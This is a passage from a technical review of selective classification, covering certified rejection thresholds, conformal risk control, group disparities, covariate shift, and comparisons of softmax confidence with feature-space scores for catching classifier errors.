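The number of correctly classified accepted examples needed, with no errors among them, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. A million rules would need 328.

Gogulapati corrected for 315 rules, one for each combination of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes. With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846, of which 15 were misclassified (1.8%). The upper bound on the error rate would have been about 2.7% for a single rule, and the correction raised it to 4.0%, still within the 5% limit. On the test set, the rule answered 84.8% of images with an error rate of 2.05%. The certified rules answered 80.6% of test images with 500 calibration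 images and 70.8% with 250, so a larger calibration set mainly increases coverage.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The user lists the thresholds in advance, for example from strictest to loosest, and tests each one at the full level $\delta$ until one fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses this method with 200 thresholds and notes that it stays valid even if the risk rises and falls along the list.

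If the procedure starts at a threshold that accepts only 20 calibration examples, it stops immediately, because that threshold cannot pass a 5% limit. *Learn then Test* (2021) therefore also describes a version with several starting points, which divides $\delta$ by the number of starts. Both versions certified considerably more than Bonferroni in the paper's experiments.

A user can also choose one threshold on separate development data and use the calibration set only to test it. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a guarantee of this kind. This method needs no correction for testing multiple rules, but the user has to divide the labelled data, and if the threshold fails, the same calibration set can't fairly test another.

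### The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, combined the binomial bound with a search over thresholds. Their procedure, called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), works with any confidence score:

1. It sorts the $m$ calibration examples by score.
2. It sets the threshold at the middle example and counts the errors among the examples it accepts.
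3. It computes the Clopper–Pearson bound, with $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds it will try.
4. If the bound is below the user's limit, it lowers the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise it raises the threshold.
5. It repeats this, halving the range each time, and returns the last threshold with its bound.

The search tries $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ thresholds, which is ten for $m = 1{,}000$ examples. With $\delta$ divided by ten, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% requires at least 104 accepted examples, even if none is misclassified.

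However, each threshold after the first depends on the errors already counted, while the proof sketch treats the thresholds as fixed. Dividing by ten should still be enough if the true selective risk always rises with coverage, because the search can then reach an unsafe threshold along only one path. If the risk can also fall, the cautious choice is to divide by all 1,000 thresholds the search might have tried, which raises the minimum number of accepted examples from 104 to 194.

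SGR guarantees the bound it returns, which can be above the limit the user asked for. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far above that limit if the score ranks inputs very badly, so users should check it before deploying the rule. SGR also does not guarantee coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by certifying the error rate and the acceptance rate together.

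The best-known result from 2017 was for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five most probable. Using SGR with softmax probability and about 25,000 calibration images, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. The network answered 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong. They called an error rate this low unprecedented, and the result showed that a useful guarantee could be added to an existing deep network.

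The published counts don't quite support the stated confidence, though. The calibration set contained about 269 errors among about 14,800 accepted images. If the true error rate were 2%, a count this low would occur about 5% of the time. At 99.9% confidence, the formula gives a bound of about 2.3% for these counts. The error rate on the test images still stayed below the reported bound in every experiment in the paper, so the rules worked well. Jürgens and colleagues were still using SGR in 2026 to identify molecules.

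### Selective Conformal Risk Control

Conformal methods usually return a set of labels instead of one, and limit how often the true label is missing from the set. They rely on exchangeability, meaning the calibration examples and the new input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) adds abstention in two stages. The first picks a score threshold that accepts at least a chosen share of inputs. The second uses the accepted calibration examples to decide how many labels to list for each accepted input.

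One variant, SCRC-T, includes the new input's score when computing the threshold, because using the calibration examples alone would treat the new input differently from the others and break exchangeability. The threshold must then be recomputed for every input. A faster variant, SCRC-I, computes the threshold once and allows for error in the measured coverage. With 1,000 calibration examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it uses 65.7% in place of a measured coverage of 70%.

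This guarantee defines an error differently from SGR's. A prediction set that lists "cat" and "dog" is correct for either animal, so the method can satisfy a strict error limit by listing more labels instead of abstaining more often. It can therefore meet a minimum coverage that SGR might be unable to reach.

SCRC-T's guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. If half of them led to 2% errors and half to 8%, a 5% limit would hold on average, but a user with an unlucky calibration set would get the 8% rule. SGR is meant to limit the probability of getting such a rule. SCRC-T's weaker guarantee needs only 19 accepted examples without an error for a 5% limit, compared with 59 for the binomial bound at 95% confidence. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would still pass the 19-example test 13.5% of the time.

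Xu and colleagues state that SCRC-I's limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set. Their proof uses this probability only for the coverage estimate and still controls the loss on average, so SCRC-I's guarantee seems weaker than SGR's.

Both variants met their targets in experiments. With 70% coverage and a loss limit of 10%, SCRC-I listed an average of 2.45 labels per image on CIFAR-10 and 2.57 of five severity grades on retinal photographs. Narrowing a patient's disease to two or three grades out of five may not help a doctor much.

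Other conformal methods predict a single label. *LEC* (2025) limits the error rate of accepted labels, again on average over calibration sets. Standard conformal risk control assumes that the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, but selective risk can rise when the classifier rejects more inputs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by measuring how much the chosen threshold can change when the data change slightly.

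### Some groups can have far more errors

A limit on the average error rate can be met even when a small group has a high error rate. Suppose 90% of accepted inputs come from group A, where 1% of answers are wrong, and 10% come from group B, where 30% are wrong. The selective risk is 3.9%, so a certificate that it is at most 5% is correct but offers little protection to group B.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem in five image and text datasets. In each, a network could do well on average by using a clue that fails for some groups. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered only the half of inputs it was most confident about, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

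Abstaining can even lower accuracy on a group. When a network was trained to recognise hair colour, the worst group was typically blond men, who were rare in the training data, and accuracy on the worst group fell as the network abstained more. Another task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Patients with this condition often have a chest drain, so a network can learn to look for the drain. It then tends to miss patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis matters most. According to the Stanford AI Lab, worst-group accuracy on the X-rays and two of the other collections rose by at most 10 percentage points until the network was answering so few inputs that the figures became noisy.

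Jones and colleagues explain these results through the margin, which equals the network's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the margins closest to zero. For example, if a group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the network abstains when its confidence is below 1, abstaining removes the margins between −1 and 1.

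| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

For a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, abstaining provably raises accuracy if the classifier's accuracy without abstention is above 50%, and lowers it if that accuracy is below 50%. Real margin distributions are often asymmetric, and accuracy can then rise at first and fall later as the classifier abstains on more inputs.

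Jones and colleagues had some success with group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network to reduce the loss of the group with the highest loss. Abstaining then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, but this method requires group labels for the training data. One can also certify each group separately if the group is known when the classifier is used. With 20 groups and a Bonferroni correction, a 5% limit requires at least 117 accepted examples from each group, or 2,340 in total.

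### When the inputs change

All these guarantees require calibration examples from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier receives in use. If group B grows from 10% to 30% of accepted inputs, the selective risk in the example rises from 3.9% to 9.7%, even though the classifier is no less accurate on either group. This change in the inputs is called covariate shift, and the 5% certificate no longer applies once it occurs.

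Zhou and Wang tested how certified rejection rules perform on groups absent from the calibration data. In simulations, the rules exceeded their error limits in at most 1% of trials when the calibration and test data contained the same groups, but in 9% to 30% of trials when the test data came from other groups. The chosen confidence level allowed only 10%. Zhou and Wang also calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on images from some generators and tested it on images from others. The detector never exceeded its 20% error limit when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always exceeded it when the test set included all three.

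One approach sets a threshold for each known group and uses the strictest. In simulations with a 10% error limit, this cut the share of trials over the limit from 27% to 1%, but it also cut coverage from 62% to 2%. It still gives no guarantee for a group harder than all the known ones.

If the shift is known, weights can correct for it. Let $w(x)$ be the density of the new inputs at $x$ divided by the density of the calibration inputs. Averaging over the calibration distribution, the selective risk after the shift is

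$$\frac{E[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[w(x)\,g(x)]}$$

In the example, accepted inputs from group A get a weight of 0.7/0.9 and those from group B a weight of 3, ignoring a common factor that cancels. The formula then gives 9.7%. It assumes that the label probabilities at each input haven't changed, and it doesn't work for inputs unlike any in the calibration set.

Estimating $w$ for photographs brings back the dimension problem, because $w$ is a ratio of densities over all the pixels. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied certificates for both an error limit and a minimum coverage, and proved that if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can work for every possible shift, however much data it has. Their practical method assumes that inputs fall into a fixed list of cells and that the shift changes only how common each cell is.

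Liu and colleagues' certificate covered 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with exact weights, but only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version exceeded its limits. Three simpler methods without this joint guarantee clearly violated the requirements in 40, 108 and 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from Wikipedia articles to news stories, their method did not issue a certificate. This is useful because it lets the operator know that labels from the new source are needed.

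### How to notice that a guarantee has lapsed

A change in coverage is the easiest warning sign to check because checking it requires no labels. If a threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration examples but accepts only 780 of the next 1,000 inputs, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Stable coverage is less informative, because a network can be just as confident on unfamiliar inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests that compare the features of new inputs with those of older ones. These tests can detect a shift that leaves coverage unchanged, but they can't show whether errors have become more common, and they miss any change that the features don't reflect.

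To check the error rate directly, the operator needs labels for a random sample of accepted answers. Many systems collect labels only for rejected inputs, which go to a doctor or another reviewer, and these labels don't show how often accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate is no more than 5%, a sample of 200 accepted answers will contain 16 or more errors less than 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 10%, it will do so about 86% of the time. The operator should also count errors separately for each hospital, camera or patient group, since the error rate in a small group can rise without much effect on the overall rate. Repeated checks need their own correction for multiple tests, because a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

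## Do feature-space rules catch more errors than output confidence?

A developer can certify an error limit with any confidence score, but a score that better separates errors from correct predictions lets the classifier answer more inputs within that limit. A fair comparison of output scores, such as maximum softmax probability (MSP), with feature scores uses the same classifier and test inputs for both. It must also measure how well each score separates the classifier's errors from its correct predictions, not just how well it detects outliers.

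Earlier large comparisons favoured output scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that maximum softmax probability (MSP) is often hard to beat, according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* The second paper also cites a 2023 study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, which found that temperature scaling can improve selective classification, though this method adjusts only the output. Newer experiments include feature scores designed to find errors, as well as combinations of features and outputs.

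### Four classifiers, each with the same test data for every score

Heng and Soh compared scores on four trained classifiers:

- CLIP learned from images paired with captions. It labels a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class.
- EVA is a large network trained on the ImageNet labels.
- ResNet-50 is a much smaller network trained only on ImageNet.
- DistilBERT is a small language model that they trained to rate Amazon reviews.

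The image tests used ImageNet and six other collections that share its labels, including sketches, corrupted photographs and objects in unusual positions. Heng and Soh mixed each of the six with ordinary ImageNet photographs, so each score was tested on familiar and shifted inputs together. They ran all seven tests on CLIP, but tested EVA and ResNet-50 only on the four that cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

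The table gives the average AURC, multiplied by 100. The two difference scores, $\Delta$-KNN and $\Delta$-MDS, compare an input's distance to correctly classified training examples with its distance to misclassified ones. The last row shows the best sum of a difference score and an output score for each classifier.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.43 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
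| Logit gap | 5.67 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 9.83 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.3 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| $\Delta$-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| $\Delta$-MDS | 6.50 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| SIRC | 14.8 | 5.87 | 31.3 | 14.0 |
| Best sum | 5.01 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 13.6 |

Plain distances did worse than MSP for all four classifiers. The difference scores did much better than plain distances, lowering CLIP's average AURC by about 40%. Yet for every classifier, the better of the two output scores beat every score that used features alone. Some individual test sets were exceptions. For CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, $\Delta$-KNN had an AURC of 4.60, compared with 4.83 for the logit gap.

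Features helped most when added to the output. Compared with the better output score, the best sum lowered AURC by 12% for CLIP, 6% for EVA and about 2% for the other two models. The smaller gains are hard to judge because the results have no confidence intervals. Choosing the best of several sums after seeing the test results also makes the last row slightly too favourable. On the sketch test with ResNet-50, MSP had a lower AURC (23.4) than Heng and Soh's best sum (24.1), although they state that their methods outperform all the baselines on that model.

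They also recommend EVA over CLIP because EVA's average AURC was 3.86 and CLIP's was 5.01, but these averages cover different tests. On the four tests that both classifiers took, CLIP's best average was 6.43, so EVA's advantage is larger than they say. The comparison mostly reflects the classifiers' accuracy, which was 84.3% for EVA and 80.4% for CLIP on ImageNet.

### Does CLIP give the output scores a fair chance?

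CLIP shows the largest gain from features, but the difference scores had an advantage because they need ImageNet's labels to identify which training images CLIP classified correctly. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without having trained on those labels, and MSP and the logit gap don't need them either.

Heng and Soh tested how much this matters by using only part of the labelled training set. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the logit gap alone had an AURC of 4.83.

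| Share of labelled training images used | Logit gap plus $\Delta$-KNN | Logit gap plus $\Delta$-MDS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.81 | not possible |
| 1% | 4.58 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| 100% | 3.98 | 4.13 |

With 0.1% of the labels, or about one image per class, adding $\Delta$-KNN made almost no difference. With 1%, adding $\Delta$-MDS more than doubled the AURC, because there were too few examples to estimate the class means and covariances. $\Delta$-KNN is therefore the better choice for a user with few labels, and a user with no labels has to rely on the output.

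Someone with the whole labelled training set could also train a new last layer on CLIP's features, which might improve both its accuracy and its output scores. Heng and Soh did not test this. EVA offers a fairer comparison because it was trained on ImageNet labels, and its gain from using features was about half as large.

CLIP's MSP may also have done poorly because the logits were too small. CLIP measures how well an image matches each text by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. It normally multiplies the similarities by a learned constant, often about 100, before applying the softmax. Heng and Soh describe the logits as plain products of the image and text vectors, use a temperature of 1, and don't mention the constant.

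Without it, the softmax would be almost uniform. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and all but the top two have a similarity of 0.10.

| Input | Best similarity | Second-best | MSP without the constant | MSP with a constant of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00122 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.00120 | 0.99998 |

Without the constant, MSP ranks A as safer even though its two best labels are almost tied. The other 998 classes make up nearly the whole sum, so the second-best label hardly affects the score. MSP then ranks inputs roughly by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. The published results fit this explanation, since MSP and the largest logit had the same AURC, 9.08, on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

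The logit gap doesn't have this problem because its ranking doesn't depend on scale. CLIP's drop in AURC from 8.43 with MSP to 5.67 with the logit gap may therefore come partly from a poor choice of scale for MSP. The logit gap achieves most of the full drop from 8.43 to 5.01 without using features, so features don't explain all of it.

### Combining features with the output

Heng and Soh's sum is $s_1 + \lambda s_2$, where $s_1$ is a difference score and $s_2$ an output score. They recommend choosing the weight $\lambda$ so that the two terms have similar magnitudes. If one score typically varies by 1,000 and the other by 1, the smaller one would have almost no effect on an unweighted sum. To combine $\Delta$-MDS with the logit gap, they used a weight of 10,000 for CLIP and 1,000 for EVA, so a weight chosen for one network may not suit another.

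Adding two scores of the same kind helped less. For CLIP, the sum of the two difference scores had an average AURC of 6.16, worse than the 5.89 of $\Delta$-KNN alone. Adding MSP to the logit gap lowered AURC only from 5.67 to 5.61. This supports the idea that feature-based and output-based scores make different mistakes.

SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, combines the two by multiplication. In the version that Heng and Soh tested, the score is

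$$-(1-\text{MSP})\left(1+e^{-(N-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma$$

where $N$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on familiar data. The second factor is 1.05 when $N$ is average, 2 when it is three standard deviations below average, and 8.4 when it is five below. SIRC therefore follows MSP closely unless the features are unusually weak.

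For example, an input with an MSP of 0.98 and features five standard deviations below average gets a score of −0.168. An input with an MSP of 0.85 and average features gets −0.157. SIRC would reject the first input before the second, whereas MSP would do the opposite. SIRC's order makes sense if weak features are a sign of an outlier.

SIRC did worse than MSP for all four classifiers in the table. On CLIP, scale may again be the reason. If MSP is about 0.001 for every input, $1-\text{MSP}$ is always about 0.999, and SIRC ranks the inputs almost entirely by $N$. Its normalised AURC on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 1.04, slightly worse than a random ranking. That explanation does not apply to ResNet-50, where SIRC's average AURC was nearly twice that of MSP. The result is surprising, since SIRC was a strong competitor in the experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues.

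A third way to combine scores is to learn the weights from errors. Gogulapati did this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of 92.9%. The feature score was the distance to the centroid of the predicted class, after scaling each of the 512 features by its standard deviation. Gogulapati then fitted a logistic regression to predict errors from MSP, entropy and this distance, on 1,000 images not used to train the network. The table includes the coverage certified at a 5% error limit with 500 and 1,000 calibration images.

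| Score | Error AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted | Certified coverage, 500 images | Certified coverage, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 283 | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Centroid distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 | none | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 | 286 | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Error AUROC measures how well a score separates errors from correct predictions. Misclassified images lay farther from their predicted class on average, so distance contained some information about errors. But adding it to MSP and entropy made the ranking worse. Among the 5,000 images ranked most reliable, the combination had four times as many errors as entropy alone. Among the top 9,000, the two had almost the same number.

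Gogulapati suggests a possible reason for this pattern. The network gave most images an MSP very close to 1, but a few low values raised the standard deviation to 0.074. MSPs of 0.999 and 0.990 therefore differ by only 0.12 standard deviations, even though the second implies ten times the probability of error. Because logistic regression adds up standardised signals, an ordinary difference in distance can outweigh this gap and reorder the confident predictions. A regression that fits the probability of error well over all the images may still rank the safest ones poorly. Gogulapati did not test this explanation, which could be done by replacing each signal with its rank before combining them.

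The difference in AUROC between the three-signal combination and the combination of MSP and entropy was 0.042, with a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.049. This interval accounts for the choice of test images but not differences between training runs. There was only one run, on one data set with one architecture. The distance ignores correlations between features. It also uses only correctly classified examples, so it does not test the difference scores.

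In both studies, plain distance is a worse score than MSP. Their results conflict on whether adding features helps, but they used the features differently. $\Delta$-KNN and $\Delta$-MDS use the positions of past errors, whereas a centroid distance only measures how typical the features are. Running $\Delta$-KNN and $\Delta$-MDS on Gogulapati's network would show whether this difference explains the conflict, although the network fitted its training images so well that there may be few training errors to use.

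### New domains and unknown classes

Feature scores should be more likely to catch more errors than output confidence when test inputs come from a new source. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested nine scores on nine kinds of classifier across 32 tasks. In each task, they trained the classifier on several kinds of images, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and tested it on another, such as cartoons. They set each threshold to accept 95% of images of the familiar kinds, then measured how much rejection raised accuracy on the new kind.

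The table gives the median gain in percentage points and the median share of new images that each rule accepted.

| Collection | Nearest neighbour, gain | Nearest neighbour, coverage | MSP, gain | MSP, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four artistic styles) | 11 | 66% | 7 | 84% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 8 | 82% | 8 | 84% |
| VLCS (photographs from four data sets) | 2 | 87% | 2 | 93% |
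| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 32 | 37% | 4 | 85% |
| DomainNet (six artistic styles) | 4 | 85% | 3 | 94% |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 4 | 28% | 4 | 60% |

The nearest-neighbour rule's 32-point gain on wildlife cameras may partly reflect its lower coverage. It accepted less than half as many images as MSP, and a stricter threshold would have raised MSP's accuracy too. Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for three other scores. Neither the largest logit nor ViM was clearly better on the wildlife images, and the largest logit was slightly better on PACS. ViM turns the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data into an extra logit. The third score, a density score based on Gaussian mixtures, was clearly worse on both collections.

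Thresholds still matter in practice because a user may have no labels from the new source to adjust them. Accuracy on the wildlife images accepted by nearest-neighbour distance was typically 8 points below accuracy on familiar images, compared with 38 points below for MSP. The distance rule rejected most images from the unfamiliar cameras, while MSP kept accepting wrong answers.

Nearest-neighbour distance can also reject images as too unfamiliar when the classifier could label them correctly, and it rejected many such images of car interiors. Both rules typically matched the accuracy on familiar images, but MSP answered 60% of the new images, compared with 28% for nearest-neighbour distance.

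Müller and colleagues also tried to choose thresholds that would keep accuracy in a new domain as high as on familiar data. They learned how each score relates to the probability of error on familiar data and assumed the relation would hold in the new domain. With these thresholds, ViM reached the target accuracy in most cases, but with low coverage. The largest logit kept more coverage but often missed the target, for instance on the wildlife images.

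Feature-space rules do better relative to output confidence when the test set includes images of unknown classes. When Müller and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of the test images with objects from classes the network had never learned, the benefit of rejection grew most with ViM. Nearest-neighbour distance showed the same tendency, but its results varied too much to be statistically significant. MSP and the largest logit benefited less. Every answer on an unknown class is an error, so a score that detects novelty also detects some errors.

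Heng and Soh found a similar effect when they mixed ImageNet photographs with outliers from four other collections. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over the four mixtures.

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 11.6 | 8.20 |
| Logit gap | 9.73 | 6.80 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 13.1 | 6.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.0 | 6.60 |
| Difference score | 9.09 | 5.70 |
| Difference score plus logit gap | 8.31 | 5.75 |

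The difference scores, $\Delta$-KNN for CLIP and $\Delta$-MDS for EVA, beat the output scores for both classifiers. With EVA, even plain distances beat both output scores, although they did worse than both when every image belonged to a known class. In theory, $\Delta$-MDS can give its highest confidence to an input far from all the training data, but this evidently did not happen often enough with these outliers to make the ranking poor. SIRC was designed for such mixtures, yet it again did worse than MSP, with an AURC of 28.4 for CLIP and 8.96 for EVA.

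How much a user gains from features therefore depends on how many outliers the classifier will meet.

### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

Jürgens and colleagues compared rejection scores outside image classification, using a network that ranks candidate molecules by predicted substructures. Plain feature distances barely beat random rejection. The best score depended on what counted as an error. The table gives normalised AURC when success means ranking the correct molecule first and when it means ranking it among the first 20.

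| Score | Correct molecule first | Correct molecule in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Gap between the two best candidates | 0.439 | 0.696 |
| Ensemble's entropy over the candidates | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Instability of the first 20 across the ensemble | 0.524 | 0.324 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.390 |
| Ensemble's entropy over the substructures | 0.917 | 0.911 |
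| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.985 | 0.929 |

The gap between the top two candidates did worse than the top probability, unlike the logit gap in most of Heng and Soh's image tests. It ignores every candidate below second place, which matters when there are as many as 256. It is even less suitable when the correct molecule only has to be in the top 20, because two nearly identical molecules at the top make the gap small even though both are in the top 20.

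For the broader definition, the best score measured how much the ranks of the first 20 candidates varied across the ensemble's five networks. Ranking spectra by how few candidates they had also worked better than ranking them by top probability. A list of 25 candidates, for example, will usually have the correct molecule in its first 20 however the network ranks them.

Uncertainty about the substructures barely helped predict either kind of success, even though the substructures determine the ranking. A confident substructure prediction can still match several similar molecules almost equally well, and a vague one may be enough if the other candidates look very different. The same scores were informative when Jürgens and colleagues measured errors in the substructures instead. A score seems to work best when it measures uncertainty about the decision the user cares about, which distance in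 feature space was not designed to do in any of these tests.

The ensemble's entropy was only slightly better than the top probability at predicting whether the correct molecule ranked first, and computing it requires running five networks. Jürgens and colleagues therefore describe the top probability as a strong baseline that takes little compute. They got similar results with a different network architecture, a transformer.

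### How much can a better score achieve?

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares a selective classifier with an oracle that ranks all errors last. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is $a$, the oracle's accuracy is 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The gap between them is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy at the same coverage.

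For a fixed classifier, the gap has two parts:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{oracle} - \text{ideal ranking}) + (\text{ideal ranking} - \text{actual score})$$

Each name stands for the rule's accuracy at the chosen coverage. The ideal ranking orders inputs by their true probability of a correct prediction, as Chow's rule requires. The second part is the ranking error, the only part that a better score can reduce.

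In the earlier example, five equally common kinds of input have error probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.42. The classifier is right 82% of the time, so the oracle can avoid accepting any errors at 60% coverage. A flawed score might put the third and fourth kinds in the wrong order.

| Rule at 60% coverage | Error probabilities of the accepted kinds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | only correct predictions | 1.00 |
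| Ideal ranking | 0.01, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Flawed score | 0.01, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.88 |

A better score can close only 6 percentage points of the 12-point gap. The other 6 come from the classifier's errors on the three safest kinds of input. If the classifier already chooses the most probable label, these errors come from ambiguity in the data. If not, a larger network or more training data may reduce them.

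The paper gives an upper bound on the gap, with separate terms for these two causes, which it calls Bayes noise and approximation error. A third term covers ranking error, a fourth covers chance variation in a finite test set, and a fifth covers imperfect training and changes in the data. The printed formula for approximation error seems to contain a mistake, because it is zero whenever the classifier answers "positive", however bad that answer is. The five causes are still a useful checklist.

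Calibration that keeps inputs in the same order does not change the ranking error. Histogram binning can increase it because it gives every input in a range of scores the same value, so the choice of which of them to reject becomes random.

In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities better calibrated but left the gap nearly unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples as the network learns, reduced the gap slightly. An ensemble of five networks reduced it most, but an ensemble also changes some predicted labels, so its advantage does not come only from a better ranking.

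Other experiments show that much of the gap can come from factors other than the score. More powerful networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. The gap was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about, and it grew as the researchers corrupted the test images more severely. A feature score cannot resolve disagreements about labels, but it might help with corrupted images if the corruption changes the features.

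Feature-space scores often catch fewer errors than output confidence, even though the features contain all the information in the logits. This happens because the scores measure something other than the probability of error, or estimate it from too few examples. The last layer has learned from every training label which feature differences matter for the prediction, while a plain distance treats many irrelevant differences as important.

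To check whether a network's features contain useful information that its output lacks, a developer can train a second model to predict from the features whether the network's answer is right, then compare it with MSP on new examples. If the second model ranks errors better, MSP still has some ranking error and a feature score may be worthwhile. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* links this check to a strict form of calibration, which requires the probabilities to be accurate within many groups of inputs as well as on average.

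A negative result is harder to interpret, because a different model or more data might have succeeded. Errors to learn from are often scarce. The 1,000 images Gogulapati used to fit the combined score included only 76 errors, so a logistic regression on all 512 features would have had almost seven weights per error.
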